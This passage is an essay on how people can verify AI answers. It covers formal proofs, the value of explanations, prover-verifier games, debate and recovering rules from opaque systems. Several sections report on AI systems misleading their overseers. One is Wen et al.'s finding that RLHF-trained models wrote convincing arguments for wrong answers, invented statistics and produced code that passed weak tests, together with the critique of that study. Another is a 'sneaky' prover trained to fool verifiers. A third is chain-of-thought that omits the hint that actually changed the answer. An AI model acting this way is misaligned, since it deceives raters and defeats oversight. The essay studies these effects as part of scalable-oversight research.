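In 1979, the year of Tymoczko's paper, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof does not make a theorem certain by itself. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere. The three opposed plans to prove computer programs correct because they thought the proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to study in this way.

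DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument after OpenAI's release, beginning with definitions. Euler's formula is V − E + F = 2 for a solid with V corners, E edges and F faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of it. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they settled which solids the theorem covers. A program that checks a proof will not detect that the definitions describe the wrong solids.

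This is Buzzard's first question. It is serious for long and unfamiliar definitions, but less so for a statement as short and well examined as the Riemann Hypothesis. DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that formal checkers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, because the definitions are constantly revised. The events of 21 November are hard to reconcile with that prediction.

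They also ask who checks the checker. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson pointed out that software for inspecting other software depends on still more software, any of which could be corrupt. Neither Con-leche nor a human referee removes this problem entirely, and human readers accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) gives a more recent example. MIP* = RE is a theorem about what a verifier can learn by questioning provers who share quantum particles. AI agents translated into Lean a published proof, about a hundred pages long, of a theorem it relies on, and found errors that human review should have caught. The theorem lacked two necessary conditions, and several of the error estimates were wrong. The agents repaired the proof and later improved the final bound.

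DeMillo and Lipton's strongest argument is about usefulness. They assume the definitions are right and the checker has no bugs, then ask what anyone gains from knowing that an unreadable proof exists. People can learn methods from a good proof and apply them to other problems. A machine-checked proof, they say, conveys a single bit of information, verified or not. When hundreds of such results appear at once, mathematicians also have to spend time working out which deserve attention. They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem and send somebody to explain it at an American Mathematical Society meeting.

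By that standard, Alpöge's proof was incomplete when he released it. He seems to agree, since he promised to learn the argument and write it up properly. But his files already gave mathematicians more than one bit of information, because people could search, shorten and extend them.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, takes a more moderate position in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority. He will not say he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. A person who tries to picture a third crossing will fail, but by trying will begin to see why the claim is true.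 Friedman thinks that a proof checker mechanises this sort of doubt, but that its certificate is a poor substitute for doubting the claim oneself.

He is right that a certificate gives nobody this experience. But if knowledge required it, hardly any mathematician would know Fermat's Last Theorem, let alone the classification of finite simple groups, and each would know only the small part of mathematics they had worked through. His standard makes more sense as advice about how mathematicians should work than as a test of whether a theorem is established. Easwaran's requirement that the text of a proof alone be able to convince experts also excludes Alpöge's original files, since no expert can read them all.

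Others accept the result first and look for understanding afterwards. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and said they looked forward to explanations of its ideas. The newsletter *Understanding AI* predicted that mathematicians would spend months studying the files for insights, but did not suggest they wait until then to believe the theorem. The paper *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) already cites the Lean proof and Sutherland's verification files.

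An unread proof can also be useful straight away. Many theorems in number theory begin "if the generalised Riemann Hypothesis is true", and Alpöge's files prove the version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody goes through mathematics removing the "if" from such theorems, and that the interesting ones were just as valuable with it. That may be true of theorems people study for their ideas, but a method people use to get answers is more valuable without the "if".

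Gary Miller's 1976 test for primes depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that if the hypothesis holds, every odd number n that is not prime has a witness smaller than 2(ln n)². For a 300-digit number, that limit is at most about 954,000. The owner of the sealed box can therefore check whether it was right to call such a number prime by trying every b up to the limit. If none is a witness, the number is prime. Without the hypothesis, the same calculation would be only very strong evidence. The method of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena already gives a proof without the hypothesis, but trying a fixed list of b's is simpler. The owner can rely on this simpler test without reading Alpöge's proof, provided she trusts the programs that checked it.

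## Does asking for an explanation make an answer easier to verify?

Few answers come with a formal proof, so people who doubt a language model's answer usually ask it to explain the answer in ordinary words. Teachers do the same with pupils. A pupil who correctly sets out the long multiplication for 17 × 23 can probably work out thousands of other products, whereas writing only 391 shows that the pupil got this one right.

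### One explanation in place of many questions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, turn this idea into a calculation. They define understanding entirely by answers, so the same test applies to a person and a machine. A subject, which they call a scope, is a set of questions with a probability of asking each one. Every answer gets a score from 0 (ridiculous) to 1. "I don't know" might score 0 as an answer to 1 + 1 and high for a famous unsolved problem.

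An agent understands the scope if its average score reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a very small limit. The limit excludes a system that answers most questions very well but gives ridiculous answers to a few. Leyton-Brown and Shoham do not require the chance to be zero, because no finite test could show that it is, and because people who understand a subject also lapse occasionally.

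They set the limit so that a system has a 95 per cent chance of answering 100 questions without giving a ridiculous answer. If r is the chance of a ridiculous answer to each question, (1 − r)^100 must be at least 0.95, so r can be at most about 0.00051, or one in 1,950. By the 3/n bound, a tester needs about 5,840 random questions with no ridiculous answer to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this limit. If one answer is ridiculous, the tester needs about 9,250 questions. If a person marks the answers at $10 each, the shorter test costs about $58,000, and the tester has to repeat it when the model changes.

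Suppose that half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature. If the tester sees that the system's stated procedure for multiplication is correct, only the literature questions need testing. Because they make up half the total, the chance of a ridiculous answer to one of them can be twice as high, about 0.00103, without exceeding the overall limit. Testing then takes 2,920 questions instead of 5,840. If correct procedures covered 99 per cent of the questions, 57 test questions would be enough.

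A stated procedure can also expose a fault that random questions would almost certainly miss, such as the one in the sealed box's rule for recognising primes.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that the saving depends on two assumptions. The system must have actually used the procedure in its explanation, and it must apply that procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 seems to violate the first assumption, so knowing that carrying is a sound method doesn't help us predict which sums the model will get wrong.

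Leyton-Brown and Shoham also reproduce a conversation with ChatGPT from November 2023. Event B happens during event A, and event C starts after A starts and ends before B ends. This information doesn't settle whether B or C started first, but ChatGPT gave wrong answers with convincing explanations. They therefore give credit only for exact procedures, such as a program or a lookup in a particular table. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, we know the program produced the answer, and we can run the same program on other questions.

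### How readers respond to explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an imaginary model. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether they were right or wrong. Links also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with no explanation.

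In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the kinds of explanation that users of reasoning models see. They asked people who had finished high school to judge whether answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance examination were correct. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 people.

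| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing a chain of thought raised people's acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. This is better evidence for explanations than the researchers' conclusion suggests, since they conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference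 of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The participants were poor judges of where an explanation came from. They rated 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments after the answer was given. They gave the same rating to only 56.5 per cent of the chains of thought, which the answering model had written.

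Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of an explanation depends on the task. In one study, 27 people did puzzles in which they had to choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They got 37.0 per cent right on their own and 49.8 per cent right after seeing an AI system's answer. An explanation then made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8 per cent.

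The result was very different for verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the model was right on six out of ten. People who saw only its answers got 48.5 per cent right, and people who also saw its explanations got 72.5 per cent. Those with explanations corrected 47.5 per cent of the model's mistakes, and those without corrected 27.5 per cent. Explanations by human experts helped much less. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large.

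One possible reason is that readers can compare each sentence of an explanation with the wording of a law school question, while a description of shapes is harder to match to a picture. This would fit the study with Theta, where people did better when they had a source to open or a contradiction to notice. An explanation helps most when it gives readers something they can check. Even so, people who had explanations of the law school questions missed more than half of the model's mistakes.

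### Training for approval

Developers often train models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and an automatic procedure adjusts the first model to raise the predicted rating. If the raters can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the procedure may reward both equally.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to catch a model's mistakes. In a reading task, people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long text was right. They could see the text and a model's argument for one of the answers. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and they could run their own tests on it.

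The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often. In the reading task, the proportion of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one way of predicting ratings, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the other. For programs it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. After one version of the training, people misjudged 58.5 per cent of the answers in the reading task, which is worse than random guessing.

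Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, they were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that readers found authoritative. The programs also became harder to read after training. Training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and some of the faulty programs later passed every test the students wrote.

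Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The training program had cut the texts so short that, by another model's estimate, about 87 per cent of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that predicted ratings was not given the text. Under these conditions, training could reward a convincing argument but not a correct answer. When they supplied the full texts, switched to a newer model and had it reason in writing before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent.

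The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from researchers behind the original paper, who say that many developers have to shorten texts. The researchers say they withheld the text from the rating model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

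The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but people who read the arguments still accepted many more wrong answers than before. The critique also suggests that we should expect this effect when people use a model to answer questions beyond their abilities, because they are in much the same position as a rater who has never seen the text.

### Refuting a reason that did no work

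A readable argument can also replace the grounds that actually led to an answer. The Go program AlphaGo chose its moves partly by searching through possible continuations, which a programmer can print as a list of moves. It also used a neural network's estimate of how promising each position was, which depended on patterns from an enormous number of games. Suppose a programmer tried to justify one of AlphaGo's moves by printing three continuations that turn out well. A strong player might refute all three, but the network's estimate of the position could stay the same, and the move could still be the best one.

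People have the same difficulty. Suppose the doctor senses that her patient will relapse, based on the hundreds of patients she has treated. When a colleague asks why, she says that he is sleeping badly. The colleague then shows her convincing evidence that poor sleep does not predict relapse. If she still expects a relapse, poor sleep was not her main reason, and the discussion has not tested her judgement. If she changes her mind, she may have given up a good judgement because she gave a bad argument for it.

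Requiring everyone to justify every judgement makes both outcomes more likely, because it encourages people to give arguments that their judgements don't depend on. The doctor could instead admit that she can't explain the feeling, and say what experience it comes from and how often similar feelings have been right. Her colleague could then examine that record.

If a model's stated reason for forecasting a relapse is poor sleep, researchers can also change the sleep entry in the patient's records and see whether the forecast changes. The experiments with misleading hints were similar, and the hint that changed the answer was often missing from the chain of thought.

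### Training models to write solutions that others can check

An explanation can be useful even if it does not describe how the model found its answer, as a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train models to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a less capable reader could check.

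Researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. They gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People were slower and less accurate at judging solutions the model wrote after the training than those it wrote before.

The alternative is a game between a large model (the prover) and a much smaller one (the verifier). In each round, the researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. They then train the prover in two roles, rewarding it most in the "helpful" role for right solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the next round, they train a new verifier on examples that include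 the sneaky prover's wrong solutions.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, people found its solutions as easy to judge as those of the original model, which solved fewer problems. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, such as turning one sentence into the wrong equation, and people caught fewer of them. That last result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

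The helpful prover still got fewer answers right than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax". They suggest that developers could avoid it by separating the reasoning used to find an answer from the argument used to support it, as the later "decoupled" games do.

The relative size of the two models also mattered. A verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because the sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

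The trained verifier has been shown to resist only the attacks that the researchers tried, unlike the verifier in an interactive proof. The method also needs known answers during training, so using it on unsolved problems means assuming that the prover will explain those just as clearly.

### Debate and arguments with hidden flaws

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models debate a question in front of a human judge. They hoped the judge could recognise a flaw once one of the models pointed it out. Experiments have given mixed results. In 2022 a team led by Alicia Parrish found that arguments on both sides did not help judges who had little time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that people who could not see a story answered 88 per cent of questions about it correctly after a debate between models, and 60 per cent without one. The debaters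 could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

Even with this help, a judge may not be able to follow a long argument, so one proposal is to divide it. Debater A breaks a claim into smaller claims, debater B chooses one to dispute, and A breaks that one down further, until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the main weakness of this method, the obfuscated arguments problem. Debater A may be able to divide a false claim so that exactly one part is false and neither debater can work out which.

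An example using prime numbers goes back to work by Beth Barnes in 2020. Suppose A claims that a 300-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two different 150-digit primes. A divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. The smaller prime lies in one of the ranges, so the other 999 claims are true. B can find a Miller-Rabin witness, which proves that the number is not prime, but B would have to factorise the number to identify the range that contains the divisor. If B picks a range at random, B will miss the false claim 999 times in 1,000.

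In this case B could show the judge the witness. Most questions have no such shortcut, and the judge would see an honest debater who cannot find a flaw in a false argument.

In prover-estimator debate, B gives a probability for each part instead of having to find the false one, and A has to challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low. B can say that each of the 1,000 ranges has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the smaller prime. These chances add up to 1, so B still maintains that the number is not prime. If A doesn't know where the divisor is either, A can't easily show that any estimate is badly wrong.

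The paper proves that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computation as the opponent uses, if certain stability assumptions hold. Roughly, there must be a good argument whose conclusion would stay the same if the probabilities changed very slightly. The argument from ranges does not qualify, because its conclusion depends on whether each range has a chance of 0 or of 1 in 1,000. An honest debater with a real prime would therefore need a better argument, such as Pratt's certificate. The new rules stop A from winning with an argument whose flaw nobody can find, but they do not guarantee that there is a stable argument for every true claim.

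### Recovering the rule afterwards

Researchers can also look for a system's rule themselves, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with the chick sexers. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal states and selected chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of the positions and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions.

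The players learned the concepts from examples, without anyone having to put them into words, much as sexers learn from live birds. Only four players took part, and practice alone may explain their improvement. The evidence would be stronger if the study had shown that they improved more than equally good players who spent the same time on ordinary positions. Still, the study suggests that people can learn some of what an opaque system has discovered, even when the system cannot describe it.

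Another approach is to search automatically for a description in words. In 2022 Chandan Singh, John Morris and colleagues published a method in which a language model proposes instructions that might explain a set of examples. The method tests how well each instruction, used as a prompt, leads a model to the right outputs, then keeps the best ones and generates variations on them.

Suppose someone who cannot open the sealed box uses such a search to find its rule. One candidate is "print 'prime' if no smaller number above 1 divides n", and another is the box's real rule about remainders. Up to 25 billion, the two rules disagree on only about one number in 1.1 million. Comparing them on a few thousand random numbers would probably give both a perfect score, and the search might return the divisor rule, which is not the box's rule, because it is more familiar.

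A high score can also mislead because the model following the instruction may already know how to do the task. A prompt such as "think carefully about divisors" could then produce excellent answers without stating a rule. Researchers can test whether the words contain the rule by giving them to someone who could not otherwise do the task. Biederman and Shiffrar, for example, gave their instruction sheet to people who knew nothing about chicks. If the rule is about numbers, a programmer can turn the words into a short program and run it.

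Researchers can test a candidate rule by writing down the answers it predicts for new questions, then comparing them with the system's answers. If the two agree on all n random questions, the 3/n bound limits how often they can differ, but separating rival rules takes a question on which they disagree, such as 341.

The system's mistakes are especially useful for testing whether a rule explains its answers. Many rules will match the system's correct answers because they also give the correct answers, but few will also predict its mistakes. If researchers can see inside the system, they can also change the quantity the rule mentions and check whether the answer changes as the rule predicts.

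These tests show only whether the rule describes the system, so a bad rule can pass all of them, as the box's rule about remainders would. But once the box's owner has the rule in writing, she can ask a mathematician when it fails and learn that, for numbers above 2, she needs to check only the "prime" answers.
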